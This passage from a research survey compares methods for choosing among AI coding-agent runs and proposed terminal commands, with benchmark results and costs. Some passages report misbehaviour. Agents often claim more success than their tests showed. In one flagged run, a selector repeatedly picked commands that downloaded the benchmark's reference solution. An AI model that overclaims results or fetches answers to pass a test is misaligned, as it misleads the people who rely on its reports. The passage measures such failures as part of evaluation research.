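Terminal-Bench 2 tests agents on tasks such as debugging code, resolving security vulnerabilities and assembling proteins for synthesis, according to its page on Harbor Hub. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed repair because outside software had changed, time or memory limits were too tight, or the instructions did not match the tests. Version 2.1 fixed these tasks in May 2026, and *Benchmarks as Software* found that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. Some failures on version 2.0 were therefore caused by faulty tasks, and no selector could have avoided them.

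SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports an average official fix of 13 lines, compared with 361 in SWE-bench Pro and 730 in DeepSWE, two harder sets of programming tasks.

### How the selector scores a run

Kwok and colleagues use an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge and do not train it further. It compares two runs at a time:

1. The judge reads the task, one criterion and the transcripts of both runs, and gives each run a score on a 20-point scale.
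2. The program replaces the written score with the probability-weighted average described earlier, so a judge that gives 60% to a score of 15 and 40% to a score of 10 produces a score of 13.
3. The judge repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure.
4. The program averages the 24 results for each run.

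Written as a formula, with C criteria, K repeats and p(g) the probability of score g, this is

score = (1 / CK) × Σ p(g) × g

where the sum runs over all criteria, repeats and possible scores. The program then rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and turns the difference between runs A and B into a preference:

preference for A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a preference of 0.5 and the largest possible difference gives 0.73, so a clear win counts for more than a narrow one.

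To avoid comparing every pair of runs, the selector uses a tournament. It arranges the runs in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours. Every run appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any bias the judge has toward one position. The k runs with the best results become "pivots". The selector then compares every other run with each pivot, compares the pivots with each other, and picks the run with the highest average preference. With N runs, this takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 runs and five pivots, that is 105, compared with 190 for all pairs.

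Using a tournament with five pivots instead of comparing all pairs of runs reduces accuracy only slightly. In a test with 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, the tournament scored 66.3% and the full comparison 67.4%, while a single run scored 52.6%.

Kwok and colleagues also measured how often the judge preferred a successful run to a failed one on the same task. Scoring on 20 levels instead of the coarsest scale raised the rate from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using 16 repeats instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave 75.2–76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%, the best result. Repeats help less when the judge makes the same mistake every time, which Kwok and colleagues suggest is more common on harder examples.

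The method needs the judge's probabilities, which GPT-5.5 and some other leading models do not provide. A workaround is to have GPT-5.5 write an analysis of the two runs, then have Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and score the runs. This picked the right run 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 wrote its own scores.

### What selection added

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
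| Runs per task | Five by GPT-5.5 | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 |
| Pass@1 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Score after selection | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Pass@N | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Captured share | 38% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, the method solved three more tasks than the average random pick, and the largest possible gain was eight. Some of this gain could be luck. With a possible gain of eight, the number of tasks solved by picking runs at random would have a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.5, so a gain of three is 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar gain for an earlier release of the method, from 81.8% to 86.4% with five runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Two gains of this size make luck a less likely explanation.

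The SWE-bench figure makes selection look slightly more useful than it was, because the 76.1% baseline is an average over three models. Someone with access to all three could have used Claude Opus 4.5 alone and scored 76.8%. Compared with that score, selection resolved seven more of the 500 issues, a gain of 1.4 points, and captured 18% of the headroom.

The largest gain, about 14 points, came from the pool of 20 runs with a pass@1 of 52.6%. The same benchmark was much harder for that agent than for GPT-5.5, which suggests that selection adds more when the agent often fails. But that agent's pool was also four times as large, so the two effects are hard to separate.

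### Tasks solved always, sometimes and never

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* used 445 runs that Kwok and colleagues had released, five for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The tasks fall into three groups:

| Result of the five runs | Tasks | What a selector can change |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 50 | Nothing |
| Some succeeded and some failed | 36 | Everything from success to failure |
| All failed | 3 | Nothing |

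The 36 mixed tasks include two earlier examples, the digit-reading task pytorch-model-cli and the slow database query. Any selector scores at least 50 out of 89 on these runs, and a perfect one scores 86. If one selector solves six more tasks than another, the gap is 7 percentage points on the whole benchmark but 17 on the mixed tasks, where selection matters.

These groups come from five runs of one agent, and some tasks would change groups if the experiment were repeated. A task the agent solves 95% of the time has a 77% chance of appearing in the "always" group, and one it solves 10% of the time has a 59% chance of appearing in the "never" group. With more runs, more tasks have both successes and failures. In the test with 20 runs per task, the number of all-pairs comparisons corresponds to about 69 tasks, which suggests that only about 20 tasks had runs that all succeeded or all failed.

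A task that an agent never solves can still be solvable. Terminal-Bench reports that version 2.1 has no task that every agent fails. On version 2.0, GPT-5.5 failed seven tasks in all five runs, but only one task was unsolved across all runs on the public leaderboard. At least six of the seven were therefore solvable, but a better selector could not have helped because GPT-5.5 had no successful run to choose.

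The "always" group grows as agents improve. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, so selection could add at most about 12 points for either model. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed "saturated" tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Checking the work instead of reading about it

A transcript contains only what the agent chose to look at, so if the agent never tested a requirement, a judge reading the transcript has to guess whether the work meets it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* avoids this by replaying each run's recorded commands in the task's original environment, capturing the final state and testing it directly.

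One model call lists the task's requirements from the task description, without seeing the agent's work, so that an agent cannot redefine the goal as something easier. Another looks for missing requirements and for ones so strict that they would reject a correct solution. Further calls propose a test for each requirement, run it and review the evidence. Ordinary code, not a model, then combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. Failed or impossible checks never count in a run's favour, and only a conclusive test can refute a requirement. The selector prefers the run with the best verdict.

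| Selector | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick (estimate) | about 69 | about 19 |
| Transcript judge, written scores (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 74 | 24 |
| Transcript judge, token probabilities (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent that runs checks (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect selector | 86 | 36 |

Both transcript judges use Kwok and colleagues' method. The figure for a random pick is an estimate because *Agent-as-a-Verifier* does not give the pass@1 of these runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the runs, and *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured a pass@1 of 77% for that model on the same benchmark. If the released runs were equally good, the three selectors captured about 31%, 54% and 65% of the headroom. Without that assumption, a random pick could solve anywhere from 57 to 79 tasks on average, so only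 the agent that runs checks certainly beat it.

The comparison between the two selectors that use GPT-5.6 Luna shows the value of running checks, but it puts the transcript judge at a disadvantage. The judge's method was designed to replace written scores with token probabilities, which GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide, so the judge had to use written scores. Of its 180 scores on the mixed tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The selector that runs checks beat this judge by six tasks, but it beat the version that uses token probabilities by about two.

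The scoring rule may also favour the agent that runs checks. A selector gets credit for a task if a successful run is among those it ranks highest, even if a failed run ties with it. With only five verdicts, ties are likely, and a real system would have to break them, sometimes wrongly.

Its six misses show what running checks cannot fix:

- In two tasks, it approved a failed run because it compared the work with something the agent itself had produced. One was a database recovery, where the test of the recovered records relied on the agent's own repaired database.
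- In two, it rejected the only successful run by reading an instruction too literally. One task named three software libraries that the solution could use, and the checker rejected a program because it also imported a standard part of Python.
- In two, it could not run the decisive test. One needed an image-segmentation model that the checking environment could not run.

Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra corrected some errors in selected tasks. Terra still approved the circular database check and rejected the program with the extra import, so a stronger model can still misjudge what a task requires.

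Some disagreements with the benchmark come from errors in the benchmark. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. A submitted program passed the official tests, which check only one random matrix of each size for correctness. The checker tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program returned a wrong vector because of a rounding error. A selector that correctly rejects this run can lose credit on the benchmark.

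Checking each run took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to generate it, while the transcript judge needs only seconds per task. An agent can also use the checks to repair its work before it finishes. With this feedback, an agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without it. It solved 16 tasks only with feedback and six only without it (p = 0.05).

### Why agents misjudge finished work

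Agents nearly always test their work before they submit it, so failed runs often end with a successful test, which looks like evidence of success to a judge reading the transcript. To measure how reliable these tests are, Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, all in the same simple agent set-up. Three judge models then marked the point in each run at which the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues replayed the commands up to that point in a new environment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was correct before the agent began checking it.

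The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of these runs. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks found only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Agents repaired about half of the errors they detected.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final score |
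|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of ten models | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because these were less obvious. They still did better overall because their first solutions were more often right and they repaired most of the errors they detected.

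The detection rates cover only the first round of checks, and agents often catch more errors later. GPT-5.5's score rose by 29 points between its first solution and the end of the run, and repairs after the first round account for about 19 of those points. At least 10 points therefore came from errors that the first round missed.

As with the imperfect selector described earlier, passing a check is weaker evidence of a correct solution on hard tasks, because more solutions are wrong. On average, correct solutions passed the agent's checks 90% of the time and wrong ones passed 39% of the time. If these rates held on every task, a solution that passed would have a 90% chance of being correct where four out of five first solutions are correct, but only an 11% chance where one in 20 is. Luo and colleagues do not break down their results by task difficulty, so it is unknown whether the rates stay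 constant across tasks. If agents write worse tests for tasks they understand poorly, the chance on hard tasks would be even lower.

A separate reviewer can find errors that the agent's own tests miss. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), using seven coding models on 31 Terminal-Bench tasks. In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and its own tests passed. The reviewer, a cheaper model that started without the agent's history, tried a transaction that made a balance negative. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out. The agent fixed this and passed the task. Across four versions of this procedure, reviewers raised the average score by 5.9–9.5 points and the cost by 13–25%. Asking the agent to recheck its own work when it tried to finish raised the score by 0.7–6.0 points. The versions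 that rejected the agent's attempt to finish raised the cost by 60–76%.

These gains look larger than those from choosing among five runs, which costs at least five times as much as a single run. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many tasks that agents solve inconsistently, so the gain on all 89 tasks would probably be smaller. Unlike selection, review can also help an agent solve a task that every run would otherwise fail.

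### Did the hard tasks gain more?

Neither Kwok and colleagues nor *Agent-as-a-Verifier* breaks down gains by difficulty. Their results show that selection helps on coding benchmarks, but not whether easy tasks gain more, as they did on GAIA. Sorting tasks into always, sometimes and never solved is too coarse to show this, because a task solved in four of five runs and a task solved in one of five both count as sometimes solved.

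The released runs would allow a direct test. Researchers could group the 36 mixed tasks by their number of successful runs and compare each selector with random picking, which succeeds 20% of the time on tasks with one successful run and 80% on tasks with four. SWE-bench Verified also includes human estimates of how long each issue takes to fix, from under 15 minutes to over an hour, so researchers could also compare each selector's gains across these time ranges.

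*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports pass@1 and pass@2 for six open models on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Average pass@1 was 69% on Verified and 45% on Pro, and pass@2 was higher by an average of 5.7 points on Verified and 10.3 on Pro. This headroom was larger on Pro for every model except the weakest, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which solved only 27% of Pro tasks in one run. The second run removed about 18% of the failures left by the first on Verified and 19% on Pro, so Pro offered more headroom mainly because it had more failures to remove.

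Comparing models on one benchmark gives a different result. In Luo and colleagues' runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, headroom was about the same for weak and strong models:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Headroom (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 37.1% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 56.2% | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.2% | 87.6% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 88.8% | 10.1 |

Qwen3.5-9B failed nearly three-quarters of its runs. It failed all three attempts on 63% of the tasks, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5. Most of its extra failures relative to GPT-5.5 were on tasks where a selector had no successful run to choose.

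## Terminal tasks: choosing each command before it runs

Choosing each command before it runs can help a terminal agent more than choosing among its finished runs, but the gain depends mostly on the selector. Kang and colleagues tested this with TMAX-9B, which succeeded in 50% of its runs on TerminalBench-Lite. The rate rose to 55% when it chose among its own proposed commands, and to 68% when the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them. Bhandari and colleagues gave two larger agents a separate selector on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and measured gains of 3 to 8 points, while the agents took 40–50% fewer steps.

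In both experiments the selector chose before any command ran, without the results that the step-level judge in the GAIA study could see.

### How eight proposed commands become one

Kang and colleagues' method, Mid-Harness, works between the model and the program that executes the model's commands, and changes neither. At each step it samples eight proposals and drops exact duplicates and any that the program cannot read. If only one is left, the program executes it. Otherwise the selector compares the remaining proposals in pairs, using the tournament Kwok and colleagues designed for finished runs, and the program executes the one with the highest win rate. With eight different proposals and four pivots, this takes 22 to 25 comparisons.

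In each comparison, the selector reads the task, the history and two commands, but not the reasoning that led the model to propose them. It predicts the effect of each command, gives each a score from 1 to 10 and states a preference. Clear preferences count for more than narrow ones:

weight of a comparison = max(|score of A − score of B| / 9, 0.1)

A proposal's win rate is the weighted share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A 9-to-3 win has a weight of 0.67, and a 6-to-5 win has a weight of 0.11.

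### The selector determines the gain

OpenThoughts, Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs built TerminalBench-Lite and calibrated its difficulty. Kang and colleagues left out two of its 100 tasks because of server errors and ran TMAX-9B three times on each of the other 98, for 294 runs per setting. Every row after the first uses eight proposals per step.

| Who chooses the command | Success rate | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
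|---|---|---|
| No choice (one proposal per step) | 50.00% | 69.39% |
| No selector (first proposal that the program can read) | 49.66% | 66.33% |
| TMAX-9B, picking from a list | 51.02% | 67.35% |
| TMAX-9B, scoring each proposal separately | 52.38% | 67.35% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing pairs | 54.76% | 71.43% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.14% | 75.51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, picking from a list | 68.03% | 80.61% |

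The second row is a useful control that the GAIA study lacked. Sampling eight proposals and discarding unreadable ones did not improve results, so the gains in later rows come from choosing well among the proposals.

When each model picked from a list of TMAX-9B's proposals in a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices scored 17 points higher than TMAX-9B's. The proposals therefore often included a better command that TMAX-9B did not choose. Increasing the number of proposals from four to eight added 3.4 points when GPT-5.6 Sol chose and 1.7 when TMAX-9B chose.

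Distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's answers, closed part of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol compared about 117,600 pairs of commands from 244 difficult practice tasks, and Kang and colleagues trained a copy of TMAX-9B on the resulting reasoning, scores and preferences. The copy only selected commands, while the original model still proposed them. On other practice tasks, the trained selector's top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 58% of the time, up from 39% before training.

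The measured gains have wide margins. Kang and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the 98 tasks, for agents of three sizes that compared pairs of proposals:

| Agent | Gain with untrained selector (points) | Gain with trained selector (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | +2.7 (−3.1 to +8.8) | +5.1 (−0.7 to +10.9) |
| TMAX-9B | +4.8 (−0.7 to +10.2) | +7.1 (+1.4 to +12.9) |
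| TMAX-27B | +2.0 (−3.7 to +7.5) | +5.1 (+0.3 to +9.9) |

All six estimates are positive, but only two intervals exclude zero. Kang and colleagues give no interval for the 18-point gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that gain is about three times the margin of error on the other estimates, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the cases where the trained selector disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two-thirds of the trained selector's clear errors involved what a command would do or whether it could run. In one case, the agent had to start a web service on port 9090, and the trained selector preferred a command that first killed every process whose command line mentioned that port. The command's own command line mentioned the port too, so it could kill itself before starting the service. The trained selector's agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol also fell from 68% in the first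 four steps to 54% in steps 17 to 32. This may be because later proposals are closer in quality, but if the selector becomes less reliable as a run goes on, it would help least on long tasks.

### Whether harder tasks gained more

The strongest of the three agents gained most on hard tasks, and the weakest gained least. TerminalBench-Lite labels 24 of the 98 tasks easy, 42 medium, 29 hard and 3 extreme. The table shows the gains with the trained selector in percentage points and the number of additional successful runs in brackets.

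| Agent | All 98 tasks | 29 hard tasks | Tasks with the longest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-4B | +5.1 (15) | +2.3 (2) | +11.1 (9) |
| TMAX-9B | +7.1 (21) | +6.9 (6) | +5.1 (5) |
| TMAX-27B | +5.1 (15) | +10.3 (9) | +14.1 (14) |

On hard tasks, the smallest agent gained less than its average, the middle one about its average and the largest twice its average. We would expect this pattern from elementary probability, because the tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails tend to be harder for a stronger agent. But with only 29 hard tasks, the margin of error is roughly 9 to 11 points if gains vary as much among hard tasks as among all 98. Gains were just as uneven across subjects, with TMAX-27B gaining 20.5 points on software engineering and losing 10 on scientific computing.

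The results are mixed on whether step-level selection helps most on long tasks. The longest tasks accounted for 14 of TMAX-27B's 15 additional successes, but TMAX-9B gained most on tasks of medium length. The grouping may also exaggerate the gains on long tasks, because the same ordinary runs determined the length groups and supplied the baseline score. An agent that gets stuck tends to run long and fail, so some tasks probably landed in the long group through bad luck and would have gone better in new runs even without selection.

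On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder benchmark, TMAX-9B's success rate rose from 21.72% to 27.34% (58 to 73 of 267 runs) when the model compared pairs of its own proposed commands before running one. Training the selector did not help further (26.59%). With step-level selection, the number of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three runs rose from 23 to 32. Perfectly choosing the best of three ordinary runs would have scored 25.84%, slightly less than a single run with step-level selection. Choosing between whole runs could help little here because TMAX-9B tended to solve the same few tasks each time.

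*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks from 24 Python projects. Each task asks the agent to build a working feature from a description and an exact specification of how other code will call it. The solutions need more than 100 lines of code and must pass every test. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of the tasks, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench. On average it passed 43% of the tests for the new feature, so it often built part of a feature but seldom all of it.

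With the trained selector, TMAX-9B's successful runs on FeatureBench-Mini rose from one to five, but those five came from only three tasks. Even if all 69 runs in each setting were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.21. TMAX-27B went from 12 successful runs to 16 with the trained selector and stayed at 12 with the untrained one. These results make it plausible that step-level selection can help on tasks that an agent almost never solves, but there are too few successes to tell how much.

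### Combining both kinds of selection

For each agent, Kang and colleagues also had the untrained model of the same size choose among three finished runs. The score changed by −4.09 points for TMAX-4B, +5.10 for TMAX-9B and +2.38 for TMAX-27B.

| Success rate | TMAX-4B | TMAX-9B | TMAX-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 38.78% | 50.00% | 71.09% |
| Choice among three finished runs | 34.69% | 55.10% | 73.47% |
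| Choice at every step, trained selector | 43.88% | 57.14% | 76.19% |
| Both | 46.94% | 66.33% | 80.61% |

Choosing among finished runs helped TMAX-27B less than TMAX-9B, mainly because TMAX-27B had less room to improve. Its headroom was 11.6 points, compared with 19.4 for TMAX-9B, and the two models gained similar shares of their headroom, 21% and 26%.

For TMAX-9B, the two methods together added 16.3 points, more than the 12.2-point sum of their separate gains. Choosing among three runs captured half of the headroom when the runs came from step-level selection, and a quarter when they didn't. Better runs may be easier to judge, but the difference is four tasks (a gain of nine against five), so it could be luck.

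Kang and colleagues estimated costs by applying the market price of a similar hosted model to every token the agent and the selector read and wrote. One run with the trained selector cost about $0.21 and scored 57.14%. Choosing among five ordinary runs matched that score at about three times the cost. Choosing among three runs with the selector cost about $0.80 and scored 66.33%, while choosing among seven ordinary runs cost more and scored only 59.18%.

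Most of the selector's output was the reasoning it wrote before each preference. A version trained to answer only "A" or "B" cut the cost of a TMAX-9B run to $0.16 and scored 59.18%, two points higher than with reasoning. The short answers lowered the 4B and 27B agents' scores by 1 to 3 points. Sampling five full answers for each comparison lowered TMAX-9B's score from 57.14% to 53.40%.

### Larger agents with a separate selector

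Bhandari and colleagues call their version Turn-BoN. The two agents were K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion). The selector, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read all the proposals in one list and picked one. Both selectors are stronger than the agents they guided, so this experiment is closer to the one with GPT-5.6 Sol than to those in which TMAX-9B judged its own proposals. Each combination attempted each of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks four times. The success rates in the table are averages over the two selectors.

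| Agent | Proposals per step | Success rate | Average steps | Output tokens, relative to one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

The weaker agent gained more, which fits the larger gap in ability between it and its selectors. Increasing the number of proposals from four to eight helped in only one of the four pairings of agent and selector. With Kimi-K3 as the selector, Qwen3.6 went from 189 to 207 successful runs out of 356, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it went from 187 to 186. K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight proposals under both selectors.

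Bhandari and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the success rates. The intervals on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of similar size, extend 5 to 6 points either way, so K2-Horizon's gain of 3 to 5 points could be chance. K2-Horizon beat the baseline in all four settings, but the comparisons all use the same 356 baseline runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every setting would look better than it was.

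The token figures also understate total token use because they count only the models' output. The selector rereads the whole history at every step, which adds up to a lot of input on a long run.

### How the runs ended

The two agents gained for different reasons. The table shows how their runs ended, as a percentage of all runs.

| Ending | K2-Horizon: 1 proposal | 4 | 8 | Qwen3.6: 1 proposal | 4 | 8 |
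|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| Wrong submission | 20.2 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 44.9 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
| Out of context | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Time limit | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Environment or grading failure | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

K2-Horizon submitted wrong work about as often as before. With four proposals, 3.1 points of its 4.6-point gain came from fewer runs running out of context. Another 1.2 points came from fewer failures of the test environment or the grading program. Shorter runs may give the environment less time to fail, but some of the 1.2 points may be unrelated to the selector.

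Qwen3.6's gain came entirely from a drop in wrong submissions, 10.3 points with eight proposals. More runs hit the eight-hour time limit, which Bhandari and colleagues expected because the limit was the same for all settings and selection takes time.

### Less looping and more checking

Bhandari and colleagues compared each command the selectors chose with a random pick from the same proposals. The chosen commands more often edited a file or ran a test, and less often only read something. They also tended to be longer and to chain several operations, so some of the 40–50% drop in steps comes from doing more in each step.

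In one task, the agent had to write a C program that behaves like a compiled program whose source code is missing. All four ordinary runs of K2-Horizon failed without creating the required file, and one ran out of context at step 170. In the run with selection, six of the eight proposals at step 47 kept analysing the compiled program, but one drafted the file. Kimi-K3 chose the draft, and the agent completed the task at step 84.

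In another task, Qwen3.6 had to repair a crash in the OCaml compiler. Three of its four ordinary runs failed after 219 to 316 steps, and each reread one source file 47 to 112 times. In a run with selection, five of the eight proposals at step 70 would have repeated a command that had just failed. Kimi-K3 chose one that would investigate the failure instead, and the run succeeded in 80 steps.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether whole runs had improved, using their 36 hard tasks, those that K2-Horizon had failed at least once. They worked as follows:

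1. For each task and each agent, they drew one random run from the baseline and one from each of the four combinations of selector and number of proposals. This gave 360 runs.
2. They listed 28 kinds of bad behaviour, 13 from earlier research and 15 of their own, such as retrying without diagnosing the error.
3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read each run twice and marked the behaviours it found, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. They averaged the two readings.

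| Share of runs with the behaviour | K2-Horizon: baseline | 8 proposals | Qwen3.6: baseline | 8 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 24% | 8% | 42% | 24% |
| Retrying without diagnosis | 17% | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| Insufficient testing | 11% | 7% | 49% | 30% |
| Leaving requirements untested | 21% | 19% | 68% | 49% |
| Claiming more than the checks showed | 28% | 30% | 69% | 50% |

Failed runs improved too. The average number of the 28 behaviours they showed fell from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6.

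The drop in looping mainly shows that the selector followed its instructions, which told it to mark down premature submissions and repeats of actions that had already failed. A run with half as many steps also has fewer chances to loop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which judged all the runs, had also steered the agent in two of the four selection settings, so its judgments may be biased toward those runs.

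Bhandari and colleagues do not report success rates on the 36 hard tasks, but their totals give a lower bound. K2-Horizon solved the other 53 tasks in all four ordinary runs, which accounts for 212 of its 261 successes. The remaining 49 successes came from 144 runs on the hard tasks, a baseline of 34%. With selection, the totals were 271 to 278, and the 53 easy tasks account for at most 212 of those, so the success rate on the hard tasks was at least 41–46%. Some of this rise would have happened without selection, because tasks were counted as hard if any baseline run failed, and new runs would tend to go better on them.

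A selector that rewards visible progress might also reward cheating. A judge with access to each task's files and solution checked all 2,300 successful runs for cheating and flagged 17. The rate was about the same with selection (0.7%) as without it (0.9%), but in one flagged run the selector repeatedly chose commands that downloaded the benchmark's reference solution.

### When selection at each step improves the result

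Bhandari and colleagues also derive a condition under which selection cannot lower the success rate. The condition is based on policy improvement, an idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. If an agent chooses actions that would lead to better results than its usual ones, assuming it acted as usual afterward, its overall results improve.

Take any point s in a run. Each possible action gives the agent some chance of eventually solving the task if it continues without selection. Let g(s) be the average amount by which the best of N proposals beats a single ordinary proposal, and let ε(s) be the average amount by which the selector's choice falls short of that best proposal. Selection does at least as well as the unaided agent if

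average of ε(s) ≤ average of g(s)

where both averages run over the points that the agent reaches with selection in place.

Suppose that at some step half of the agent's proposals lead to success 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A single proposal succeeds 40% of the time on average and the better of two succeeds 50% of the time, so g is 10 points. The two proposals differ in quality half of the time. If the selector picks the worse one in 20% of those cases, it loses 40 points in a tenth of all cases, so ε is 4 points and selection gains 6. A selector that picks at random loses 10 points and so gains nothing.

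The selector can therefore make mistakes at many steps and still help, provided that its good choices outweigh them overall. Extra proposals help only if they could change the result. If all eight would lead to the same result, g is zero. More proposals can also increase ε, because they give the selector more ways to go wrong. That may be why K2-Horizon did no better with eight proposals than with four, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

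Bhandari and colleagues did not measure g or ε, which would require continuing many runs from copies of the same point. That is difficult with terminal environments. The condition shows how selection can help, but it does not predict how large the gain will be or which tasks should gain most.

### How far error accumulation explains the failures

The experiments show that many failures come from bad choices within a run rather than a lack of good options. They do not show that these bad choices accumulate step by step, which is an assumption of the chain-of-steps model.

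The strongest evidence for accumulation comes from TMAX-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where one run that selected each command scored higher than a perfect choice among three ordinary runs, though only by 1.5 points. TMAX-9B both proposed and judged the commands, so the improvement did not require a stronger model. Repeating the whole run had rarely helped, because each new run was likely to go wrong somewhere.

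A gain is harder to interpret when a stronger model selects the command. GPT-5.6 Sol may catch slips that would otherwise accumulate, or it may understand the task better and steer TMAX-9B towards a solution it would not have found itself. An agent that misreads the instructions at the outset needs the second kind of help even on a short task. Most of Qwen3.6's gain seems to come from that kind of help. In one task, Qwen3.6 dismissed a failing test as unrelated to its repair in all eight proposals. The selector chose a proposal that still read the failing code, and the agent went on to fix it.

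The drop in the number of steps also counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which each step carries a fixed risk of ruining the run. Under that version, halving the steps should have raised K2-Horizon's success rate from 73% to about 85%, and Qwen3.6's from 48% to about 68%, even if the selector had not made any step safer. With eight proposals, the actual rates were 77% and 55%. The missing steps were probably mostly reading and repetition, which waste time but seldom do lasting damage, and the remaining steps were larger.

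Agents also repair many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs by agents that operate desktop software or websites. Two models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one. The agents themselves corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. Half of the corrections took at most two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78.

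| Errors in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent corrected all of them | 60.0% |
| Agent corrected some of them | 18.0% |
| Agent corrected none of them | 20.6% |

Runs in which the agent corrected only some of its errors succeeded no more often than runs in which it corrected none, so a single uncorrected error may often be enough to make a run fail. The figures do not prove this, because agents probably correct more errors on easier tasks, which they would also complete more often. Even when agents corrected every error, only 60% of runs succeeded, so some runs failed for other reasons.

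If terminal agents behave similarly, many of the mistakes a step-level selector prevents are ones the agent would have fixed within a few steps. Preventing them saves steps but rarely changes the outcome, which fits Bhandari and colleagues' finding of far fewer steps and only a modest rise in success. The larger benefit would come from preventing the few mistakes the agent cannot undo. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how early errors can spread through the agent's context and environment, so that later actions may not reverse them. Their system saves matching copies of both, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned.

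Duan and colleagues also found little sign that errors build up after a correction. When an agent had already corrected one error in a run, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time, but the gap may instead arise because some types of error are easier to correct.

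## Choosing at every step, at some steps or at the end: comparisons on the same tasks

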